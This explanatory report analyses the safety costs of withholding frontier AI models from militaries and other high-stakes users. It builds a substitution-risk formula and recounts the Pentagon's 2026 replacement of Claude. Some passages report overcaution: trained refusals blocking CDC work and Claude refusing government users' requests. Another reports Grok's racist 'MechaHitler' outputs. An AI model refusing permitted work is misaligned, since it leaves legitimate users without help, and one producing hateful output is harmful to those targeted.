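# Safety costs of pushing high-stakes users toward less capable or less tested AI models

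## What withholding a model means and who does it

Withholding an AI model means taking any step that keeps the model, or some uses of it, from a user. A substitute is whatever the user turns to instead, which may be another model, older software or work by hand. The safety cost of withholding is the extra harm that results when the user does the same work with a worse substitute. That harm can be greatest with high-stakes users, meaning militaries, intelligence agencies and cyber-defence teams, because their errors can kill people or compromise vital systems. Withholding can prevent a dangerous use, but it can also leave a dangerous task to a tool that makes more mistakes.

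### Frontier models and their high-stakes users

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models available at a given time. Most are large language models, which learn patterns from vast amounts of text and other data and generate answers, code or plans. With access to other software, they can also work as agents, carrying out a series of steps without a person approving each one.

In July 2025, the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, bought access to four families of these models. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded contracts to Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and xAI (Grok). The CDAO (2025) capped each contract at $200 million and said the money would go towards agentic workflows, but did not name the missions. Albon (2025) reports in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms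 to expand military use of AI* that the department had already expressed interest in AI for intelligence analysis, campaigning, logistics and data collection.

Much of the actual use is office work. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who is now an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop (2026) that the Pentagon is "a world of paper" where models could help fill out forms and format talking points. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, also judged summarising and drafting to be the most direct fit, though much of their evidence came from asking Microsoft's Copilot chatbot about its own possible uses. Cyber defenders use models for the more specialised work of finding and repairing software flaws before attackers exploit them.

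The best-documented military use is inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that puts satellite images, drone video, intelligence reports and the positions of forces on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that it has roughly 80,000 users. Older computer-vision models spot vehicles and buildings in images. Language models let an analyst ask the system questions in plain English, look for patterns across thousands of detections, and search the rules on which intelligence the US may share with allies. By September 2026 the Pentagon was also using Maven for supply-chain and budgeting data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

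A 2023 Palantir demonstration shows decision support, in which AI summarises, analyses or proposes options and a person decides. In AI News's account, an operator watching Eastern Europe receives an alert that military equipment is massing in a field 30 kilometres from friendly forces. The operator asks which enemy units are in the region, orders new one-metre-resolution imagery, and then asks for three courses of action against the equipment. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* reports that in similar demonstrations a chatbot such as Claude guesses the type of enemy unit, suggests responses such as an airstrike or a ground team, and helps with routes and electronic jamming.

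People take over from there. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes a targeting process in which a specialist matches targets with available munitions, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes, planners write a war plan, and an operations staff turns the plan into orders. Department policy requires humans to select every target.

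The demonstration showed planned features, and accounts of Claude's real role differ. Kahn, in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, likened Claude to a chatbot sitting on top of other software, with no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. Defense One likewise describes an interface that coordinates other modules and does not itself recommend targets. In an interview that CSIS cites, Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, put language models closer to the decision, saying they help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. On the modest accounts too, the commander's staff read the model's output, so its quality matters even where a human makes every decision. If the model mistakes an air-defence battery for a supply column, people later in the process may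 choose carefully among options that rest on the mistake.

### Classified networks

Much of this work involves classified information, which the Pentagon keeps on networks separate from the public internet. It grades its computing environments by "impact level". Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified material, and the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT FAQ* forbids users of a chatbot at that level to enter any classified data. Level 6 holds information up to the secret level, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). "Level 7" is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

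Few models run at the upper levels because getting one there is slow. The developer needs a security clearance for its facilities, the model has to pass security reviews inside the protected environment, and engineers have to connect it to the existing software. The vetting for Anthropic's clearance alone took 18 months, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), a ruling in the company's lawsuit against the department. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that even for unclassified work, ChatGPT went through months of security testing before the Pentagon approved it.

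In late 2024, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to reach the classified networks, and until early 2026 Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on them. The Pentagon had four suppliers under contract in July 2025, but as far as outsiders could tell, only one could handle classified information. A user who loses one model on an unclassified network can often open another the same day, but on a secret network in 2025, the alternative to Claude was probably older software or more staff hours, at least until a second developer was approved.

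### Four ways to keep a model from a user

A contract limit is a term that bars the buyer from using the model for certain purposes. The developer and buyer both decide on it, since the developer proposes the term and the buyer can accept it or decline the contract. Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called the policy "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the department used the model. Such a limit works only if the buyer complies. The Pentagon prefers an "any lawful use" clause, under which the developer sets no limits beyond those in the law.

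Trained refusals work differently because they don't require the buyer's agreement. The developer trains the model to decline requests that look unsafe, and users find out only when it declines one of theirs. The model can't reliably check who is asking, so it may refuse a question about a pathogen whether it comes from a government epidemiologist or a would-be poisoner. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, encountered such refusals because it was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic then worked with the agency and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. Anthropic's separate version for national-security customers, Claude Gov, exists partly to address this problem.

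A developer can also release a finished model only to users it selects, usually because it considers the model too dangerous for general sale. In May 2026, Breaking Defense noted reports that the National Security Agency, which handles US signals intelligence, was using Anthropic's Mythos, a model with significant cyber capabilities that was not yet available to the public. Organizations that aren't selected, such as a water utility, have to defend their systems with whatever is on the open market.

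In a buyer's ban, the customer withholds the model, and the developer may be willing to sell it. The strongest form in US procurement is a supply-chain risk designation, a finding that excludes a supplier's product from an agency's systems and contractors on national-security grounds. The Secretary of War makes that finding for the Pentagon, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* identifies the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 as one of the laws at issue. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded an "any lawful use" clause, Anthropic refused to give up its two remaining limits on use, and the Secretary designated the company a supply-chain risk. Two federal courts have since reached different conclusions about whether the designation was legal. The Pentagon announced agreements with eight other firms for its classified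 networks. By October it had stopped using Claude and moved to other models, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

The people who do the work have little say in a ban. In *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, Colonel Arlon Smith, who directs a Marine Corps modernisation project, told Rozouvan and Barton that the Marines would not use Claude within Maven, citing the department's guidance.

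One kind of withholding can lead to another. Anthropic wanted to keep its model from two Pentagon uses, and the Pentagon responded by giving up all uses of it. Each side holds the other responsible. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports the department's position that defence software must be available for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic says that it had dropped most of its restrictions, and that the two it kept reflected what its model could not yet do safely. Whoever is right, a developer that insists on a narrow limit runs some risk of losing the whole account, and the tasks that then go to a substitute include many it never objected to.

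### Three ways a substitute can be worse

A less capable model makes more mistakes or does the task less well, even when nobody is attacking it. Restrictions on how a model is used also matter. One official told Vincent that they could do as much in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, where they could not build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. This is one person's estimate, but it shows how such restrictions can make a strong model much less useful.

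A less tested model is one whose failures people know less about. Testing here includes both trials of the model's accuracy and attempts by security specialists to subvert it. A less tested model may turn out to be excellent, but until it is tested further, its users do not know which answers to distrust. Kahn worries that personnel who learned how Claude tends to behave will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes new ones.

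A less aligned model is more likely to behave in ways its developer and user do not want, even when it is capable of doing better. This matters more as a model acts with less supervision, because fewer people can catch the behaviour.

These faults often occur together, but Grok in July 2025 shows that they need not. The CDAO had just counted xAI among the leading US frontier developers, and its model was a serious competitor on capability. Yet an update had recently led the public chatbot to make a series of racist and antisemitic comments, including one in which, Albon reported, it called itself "MechaHitler". Lack of capability does not explain this behaviour, and whatever testers had learned about Grok before the update was a poor guide to how it behaved afterwards. The episode is weak evidence about the versions xAI later built for government. An older model that analysts have used daily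 for two years could be less capable than its rivals but have faults that everyone in the office knows. More testing can reveal a model's faults, but it will not by itself make the model more capable or better behaved.

A substitute is not always worse. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, told reporters in September 2026 that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than either. Michael was defending the department's own decision and passing on users' impressions, which are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. But a developer also has an interest in believing that its own product is the safest one available.

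### The question

Much of the case for supplying a model despite misgivings rests on harm reduction, which means making an activity that will happen anyway less dangerous instead of trying to stop it. Needle exchanges, for example, give clean syringes to people who will inject drugs regardless.

Whether withholding an AI model adds or removes harm depends on what the user will do instead, and especially on the substitution probability, the chance that a user denied one model performs the same task with another. For example, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude could not reliably conduct lethal autonomous warfare. Suppose he is right, but Claude is still the most reliable model available. If the Pentagon would respond to a refusal by putting a less reliable model in charge of the same weapons, the refusal makes wrongful deaths more likely. But the refusal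 prevents the use Amodei was worried about if the Pentagon would instead leave the decision to fire with a human operator.

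## How to compare the risks of supplying and withholding

The comparison needs one probability and three estimates of expected harm, which is the average harm over all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is. F is the expected harm if a high-stakes user gets the frontier model, S if the user works with a substitute model instead, and N if the user has no AI and relies on staff and older software. The substitution probability is p.

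F, S and N must cover the same user and the same period, and must include harm from work that nobody does. If analysts without AI read only a tenth of their reports and therefore miss the warning of an attack, the resulting deaths count toward N.

### The break-even point

If the developer supplies the model, expected harm is F. If the user can't have it, the user switches to another model with probability p and goes without AI with probability 1 − p. Withholding therefore raises expected harm when

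pS + (1 − p)N > F

The hardest case is N < F < S, where the frontier model is safer than the substitute but more dangerous than no AI. Subtracting N from both sides gives p(S − N) > F − N, and dividing by S − N gives

p > (F − N) / (S − N)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. F − N is the harm that withholding avoids when the user goes without AI, and S − F is the harm it adds when the user switches. The denominator, S − N, is the sum of the two. The break-even probability is one half if switching adds as much harm as going without AI avoids, and one quarter if switching adds three times as much.

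In other orderings, p may not matter at all:

| Harms, from lowest to highest | When withholding raises expected harm |
|---|---|
| F, then S and N in either order | Always |
| N, F, S | If p is above (F − N) / (S − N) |
| S, F, N | If p is below (N − F) / (N − S) |
| S and N in either order, then F | Never |

In the third row, the user would be better off with the substitute. Emil Michael said Maven's users were better off with newer versions of ChatGPT, for example. In such cases, withholding does harm only if the user is too likely to give up on AI altogether.

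### Two worked examples

The numbers in these examples are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary.

Suppose AI reduces errors in sorting intelligence reports, so that F = 10, S = 14 and N = 13. Withholding raises harm from 10 to 13 if the user goes without AI, and to 14 if the user switches. Expected harm ranges from 13 to 14 depending on p, so the developer can conclude that withholding increases expected harm without knowing what the user will do.

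Suppose instead that having no AI is safest, with N = 5, F = 20 and S = 30. The break-even probability is (20 − 5) / (30 − 5), or 0.6. Supplying the model produces an expected harm of 20, while withholding it produces 25 if p = 0.8 and 15 if p = 0.4. The break-even probability also depends heavily on how bad the substitute is. If S were 22, withholding would do more harm than supplying the model only if p exceeded about 0.88. If S were 50, the break-even probability would fall to 0.33.

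AI developers already make part of this comparison when they assess marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as the added risk of releasing a model openly compared with the risk from existing alternatives. The result depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, a world without modern AI systems, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. In the second example, the frontier model adds 15 units of harm against the first baseline and removes 10 against the second, so a developer could justify either supplying or withholding the model by choosing the baseline that suits it. The formula uses both baselines and weights each by how likely the user is to fall back on it. For S, the relevant model is the one this user would choose, which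 may not be the most dangerous one on the market.

### What goes into each estimate

It is hard to guess F, S or N as a single number. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, recommend tracing the causal steps from a hazard to a harm and then estimating the likelihood and severity of each pathway. For decision support, a simple version is

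harm from errors = number of tasks × error rate × share of errors that reach a decision × severity

Severity here means the average harm done by an error that reaches a decision. If the analysts in the first example have 1,000 reports to sort, the frontier model misreads 2% of them, or 20. Staff catch nine in ten of these errors, so two reach a decision and cause 10 units of harm, at 5 units each. With a substitute that misreads 2.8%, the harm is 14 units. With staff working alone, who misread 2.6%, it is 13.

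Tests can measure a model's error rate, but the share of errors that reach a decision depends on the user's staff and procedures, and their severity depends on the mission. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a way to estimate these quantities. The analyst first estimates every parameter for a world without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, and then estimates how much the models change each one. Deciding whether to withhold a model also requires estimates for its substitute, where the evidence is often thinnest. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with the existing alternatives.

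Deliberate misuse needs to be counted separately from error, because a more accurate model makes someone who intends harm more effective. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides misuse by attacker, target and method. Its scenarios range from phishing to espionage with malware that keeps changing its form. A government user may also misuse the model itself, for example by conducting the mass surveillance of Americans that Anthropic's contract prohibited.

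Adding misuse can change the decision. In the second example, suppose the frontier model would also enable surveillance that does 10 units of harm, while the substitute, which is worse at surveillance, would enable only 4. F rises to 30 and S to 34, but N stays at 5 because the surveillance programme would be impractical without AI. The break-even probability therefore rises from 0.6 to about 0.86. The frontier model is still safer than the substitute, but the buyer now has to be much more likely to switch to the substitute before withholding does more harm than good.

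### When a better model creates more work

The number of tasks is easy to overlook because tests usually hold it constant. Outside a test, people do more of a task when it takes less effort. Suppose a planning staff working by hand produces 100 strike options a month and gets 10% of them wrong. One of those ten errors reaches a decision and causes 5 units of harm. With the frontier model, the same staff produces 1,000 options a month and gets 4% wrong. Four of those 40 errors reach a decision and cause 20 units of harm in total. A substitute with a 6% error rate would cause 30 units for the same number of options.

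In the second example, the frontier model makes less than half as many errors per option as the staff do by hand, but it causes four times as much harm because 900 of its 1,000 options would not otherwise have existed. If the staff would otherwise have had to produce all 1,000 by hand, N would be 50 and the model would cut the harm by more than half.

A commander could object that the additional options also prevent harm. That may be true, and in some work it clearly is. Suppose the tasks are checks on software flaws in a water system, and a team working by hand checks 100 and leaves 900 open to attackers. If each unchecked flaw carries an expected harm of only 0.02 units, the unfinished work raises N by 18, to 23. F is now the lowest of the three, so withholding always increases expected harm. The same model with the same error rate can therefore be worth withholding from one office and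 supplying to another, depending on whether the new activity meets a need that already existed.

The frontier model can also cause more harm than the substitute if people use it more. If the planners trust the frontier model enough to produce 2,000 options with it, it causes 40 units of harm and the substitute causes 30, so withholding the frontier model lowers harm whatever the value of p. The harm grows further if people check a better model's output less carefully.

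Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) make a related objection to company policies in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. They found that the safety frameworks of at least six developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks allowed the company to weaken its safeguards if a rival had released a similarly capable model without comparable safeguards, on the reasoning that total risk would barely change. Williams and colleagues reply that accidents, such as bad health advice, probably increase with the number of people exposed to a risky model, and that a second risky model may reach people who never used the first.

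### Delay and the cost of switching

The examples so far assume that the user switches at once or never. In practice a substitute can take a few weeks to arrive, or years if it needs security approval, and the user has no AI until then. Suppose the harms in the second example are annual and the user is certain to switch. If the substitute takes three months to arrive, the first year has three months at the N rate and nine at the S rate, for a total of 23.75 units, which is worse than the 20 from supplying the model. If it takes six months, the total is 17.5, which is better. Withholding breaks even for that year at a delay of about five months, although any advantage shrinks in later years if the substitute stays in use. In the first example, where N is higher than F, the user is worse off from the first day of the gap.

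*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) includes delay in a formal analysis of whether to release an AI model's weights, the files needed to run it. The analysis considers how long each group must wait for an "adequate substitute". Whether a substitute is adequate depends on the specific job. For example, a model that can find software flaws may be unable to deploy the repairs. Commey assumes that a group has the same chance of obtaining a substitute in every short interval, so the probability of having one by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the rate of acquisition. The illustrative rate for defenders is 0.7 a year, or an average wait of about 17 months.

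Applying that rate to the second example makes p rise over time, passing 0.6 after about 16 months. Withholding lowers expected harm until then and raises it afterwards, but the harm avoided early on keeps the running total in favour of withholding for a little over three years. A decision to withhold can therefore reduce total expected harm over one year but increase it over ten, so a developer that withholds a model should set a date to review the decision.

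Delay can put users at a disadvantage when they are defending against attackers who have other sources. Commey's illustrative rate for sophisticated adversaries finding a substitute is 0.95 a year, which gives them a 61% chance of having one within a year, compared with 50% for defenders. If adversaries find substitutes faster, restriction leaves a period when they have the capability and defenders don't, and N has to include the attacks they make in that period. But Commey stresses that this alone doesn't justify release. Open weights also reach opportunistic criminals who had no other source, and nobody can recall the weights.

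Switching providers also has a cost. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), an economic model of the AI market, gives a customer the same two alternatives as the formula, to stop using AI or to change provider, and notes that infrastructure built for one model can make changing expensive. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) infers that switching costs are substantial from the fact that users keep paying several times the price of open models. Some of those users may be paying for a better product, so the price gap probably overstates the cost of switching.

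For a military user, part of that cost is the mistakes people make while they learn how a new model fails. If these mistakes add 5 units in the first year, S rises from 30 to 35 and the break-even probability falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Switching costs also make a switch less likely, so they can strengthen the case for withholding if they deter the user, or weaken it if the user switches anyway.

### Risk-tradeoff analysis

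The method comes from risk-tradeoff analysis, a branch of regulatory studies. Graham and Wiener (1995), in *Risk vs. Risk*, collected cases in which American efforts to reduce one danger to health or the environment created another. In their terms, the target risk is the danger a measure is meant to reduce, and a countervailing risk is a danger the measure itself creates. Rascoff and Revesz, in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, give the example of cyclamates, artificial sweeteners that regulators banned because they could cause cancer. Consumers turned to saccharin, which researchers then also linked to cancer.

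Graham and Wiener classify these tradeoffs by whether the new risk is of the same type as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. If the Pentagon replaced Claude with a less reliable model in the same weapons, the same civilians would face the same kind of danger. Graham and Wiener call this a risk offset. If the Pentagon put human operators in charge instead and this caused more American soldiers to die, the risk of death would have shifted to different people, which they call a risk transfer. The formula would give the same result in both cases if the number of deaths were the same, but a government might not regard them as equal.

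Wiener, in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, compares regulation with medicine, where most treatments have side effects. He recommends maximizing the reduction in the target risk minus the countervailing risk, after allowing for the cost of the analysis. He also looks for "risk-superior" changes that reduce both risks. Early passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children by the time he wrote. Weakening the airbags would save some of the children, but some adults would die as a result. An airbag that adjusted to the passenger could save more of both. The AI equivalent would be an arrangement that lowers F, so that nobody has to choose between a dangerous use and a worse model.

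Wiener warns that people exaggerate some tradeoffs. Rascoff and Revesz argue that risk tradeoff analysis is biased against restrictions because its users look for harmful side effects and ignore helpful ones. For example, stricter carbon monoxide limits for cars reduced air pollution as intended, and also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Someone who applies the method to AI could make the same mistake by counting every error the substitute model makes and ignoring helpful effects, such as additional checks that a buyer introduces because it trusts the substitute less.

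### How uncertain the inputs are

US aviation officials have argued for decades about whether to require child seats on planes for children under two, who may fly on a parent's lap without a ticket. The seats would make flying slightly safer for them, but parents would have to buy another ticket, and some would drive instead, which is more dangerous. Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003), in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, estimated that the seats would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year, and that the rule would cause more deaths than it prevented if over 5.4% of families switched to driving. This break-even probability was low because the seats would save so few lives. It fell to about 1% if the families who switched drove no more safely than average, and rose to about 12% if they drove much more carefully.

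The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that 14% of affected families would switch to driving, well above 5.4%. Its *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) based this estimate on the assumption that a third would drive on trips under 500 miles and 5% on trips of 1,000 to 1,499 miles. It projected 72 additional deaths in ten years, against at most one infant saved. But the FAA conceded that nobody had firmly established how price affects the choice between flying and driving. Newman and colleagues report that the National Transportation Safety Board had already rejected a 1995 version of the analysis because the Board thought its estimates of how many families would switch were too high.

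Estimating p for an AI model is harder, since there may be only one buyer and few precedents. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) argues against assuming that p is close to 1 whenever alternatives exist. Making pirated films harder to access has measurably reduced piracy, even though anyone determined to find them still can. But that evidence concerns casual users, and the Pentagon had three other frontier developers under contract when it fell out with Anthropic. It is better to estimate p separately for each task, because a department that would certainly find another model to summarise documents might still hesitate to let that model fire a weapon.

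*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that p depends on the available alternatives. It argues that restrictions push users towards less visible alternatives, but that subsidised access to monitored cloud services can keep more of them where auditors can see what they do. S can also change, because it depends on other developers' decisions. If each new model is allowed to be one unit more harmful than the last, ten releases can raise the harm from 20 to 30 without any single increase looking large. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore advises against comparing a new model only with those already available.

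Severity is hard to quantify, but comparing the options doesn't always require absolute values. The break-even probability stays the same if F, S and N all increase by the same amount or all double. If every option risks the same kind of error, an analyst needs only the differences between them. *MARIA* (2025) recommends this kind of relative assessment for replacing an existing process with AI when nobody can establish the absolute risk. Relative assessment doesn't help when the options risk different kinds of harm. Somebody then has to decide how many wrongful arrests are as bad as one missed attack, and people who agree on all the facts can disagree about that.

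Commey's results depend heavily on the assumptions. Tightly controlled access was the best of four release policies in 18% of 2,048 combinations of assumptions. That share fell to 8% when Commey narrowed the ranges of the assumptions and rose to 32% when he widened them. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not the probability that tight control is the right policy.

The formula also has no term for who causes the harm. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* objects that the concept of marginal risk lets developers justify unacceptable risks, and the argument that someone else will supply the model anyway has the same weakness. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could truthfully say that protecting the worker would have made no difference, because the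 other mines would have caused the disease. In some jurisdictions, courts would hold every owner liable.

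## What happened when the Pentagon replaced Claude

In 2026 the Pentagon removed Claude from its networks during a conflict with Iran, and reporters and two federal courts documented much of what followed. The government excluded Claude entirely, not just for the two disputed uses, so the case is mostly evidence about tasks Anthropic was willing to support.

### From a contract dispute to a ban

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for unclassified work. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic that it had to remove every restriction on use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei and Michael traded draft contract language by email from December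 to March. On 9 January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, which left little room for a special arrangement with one supplier.

In his emails, Amodei presented both limits as judgements about what the model could safely do. He warned, for example, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. But Anthropic held that giving up the limits would contradict its founding values, so more reliable models might not have ended the disagreement.

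The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting any limits. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior administration official said that it was often unclear which uses the two bans covered, and that it was unworkable for the military to negotiate individual cases or have Claude unexpectedly block an application. According to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026), Michael added that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred both uses. By his account, Anthropic's clauses protected nobody and created a risk that the company would dispute a lawful operation.

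The senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had earlier asked Palantir whether the military used Claude in the raid to capture Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, and had implied disapproval. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the department, or with industry partners beyond routine technical matters. Pentagon leaders were also worried about their dependence on the company. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) recounts Michael's description of how they realised that Anthropic had become indispensable and that they could lose access to it. *Anthropic ban may threaten the military's AI advantage over China* (Axios, 2026) reports that Michael also complained of "dozens of restrictions" in AI contracts signed under the previous administration.

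Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

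The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from any commercial activity with the company and gave it six months to hand over its services to another provider (Bloomberg Government, *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors*, 2026). Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for the classified networks, according to Scientific American.

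The formal steps came afterwards. Hegseth signed the supply-chain determination on 3 March, Anthropic received it by email on 4 March, and the Pentagon announced it on 5 March. Toropin (2026) called the move unprecedented. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In the meantime, the department required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude. Anthropic's lawyers told the court that this was inconsistent with treating the product as a threat. The Pentagon could reply that removing a model overnight during a conflict would also have been dangerous.

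### Six months of removal

In mid-March the Pentagon was still using Claude in its operations against Iran. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off Anthropic's products there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Parts of the military moved sooner, including the Marine Corps, which said on 20 March that it would not use Claude in Maven.

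In May the department announced agreements with several other companies for its classified networks. That month Bloomberg reported, in *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (published in The Star), that the military relied heavily on Claude for Maven in the Iran operations. Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". If both accounts are right, Maven changed models between May and the middle of the summer.

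On 26 August BFM.ru's *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября* reported that the Pentagon had removed 90% of Anthropic's products and planned to finish by the end of September. The 180 days in the March order ran out on 2 September. Eight days later, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" had moved, Vincent reports. The unchanged figure suggests that the last tenth was slow, though he may have been repeating a round number, and it could refer to systems, users or workloads. In October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude, Prensa Libre reported.

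### The rulings

Anthropic filed two court cases on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. The district court in California ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the designation also violated the statute used to justify it.

The other case went directly to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, it weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI in wartime. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the department's view that continued use of Claude posed a risk the law covers, partly because Claude had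 refused some government users' requests. The court also rejected the retaliation claim, reasoning that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the majority's view that the President and the Secretary of War must decide how to balance "the competing risks". The judges ruled on who should compare supplying with withholding, but did not make the comparison themselves. Neither the Pentagon's victory in that case nor Anthropic's in California is therefore evidence of whether the replacements are safer or worse than Claude. The California court also said that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor, so it could have replaced Claude without labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk.

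On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

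The rest of the government has not treated Anthropic the same way. Bloomberg noted in May that other agencies were using its models, and the California court found that officials were discussing work with the company on Mythos in sensitive settings. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as not entirely aligned on the company in September, when a senior Pentagon official confirmed that the ban remained. Palantir also still works with Anthropic. *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported this on 1 November, citing an interview with the chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar.

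### Where the users went

Most users went to another frontier model. In October, Sankar said the department was using models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Stan (2026) also reports, in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, that people who build applications on Palantir's software choose which model to use. Two offices that lost Claude may therefore have replaced it with models of quite different quality.

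Contractors also stopped using Claude, some before the formal determination. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that Alexander Harstrick of J2 Ventures, an investor in defence start-ups, said ten of his firm's companies had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it with another service. He explained that companies with large defence contracts interpret the department's requirements very strictly.

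In some cases, Pentagon staff went back to doing Claude's work by hand, using tools such as Microsoft Excel, an official told Reuters in a story that Air Force Times carried during the phase-out. The official gave the example of searching large datasets for information. An analyst with a spreadsheet will probably search less of the data in the same time, which raises N, the expected harm without AI.

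Others kept Claude for as long as they could. A Pentagon technologist said that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to decide whether to commit to a rival or to remove Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly.

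The military also kept using Claude in the conflict with Iran after the ban, which one expert told Reuters was "the clearest signal" of how much the Pentagon valued it. The signal may be weaker than that, because the order allowed a six-month phase-out and a commander would have had good reason to avoid changing software during operations even if an equally good model had been available.

At least one official was paying for a personal Claude subscription and told Vincent that work went much faster with it at home than on government systems. The official did not say what the work was. If officials use private accounts for official tasks, the department cannot see what they ask or check the answers, which could leave it worse off than if it had supplied the model itself.

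### What the switch cost

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing one model with another was simple. What people had built around Claude was harder to replace. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that it contained many prompts and workflows engineers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of them said that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software.

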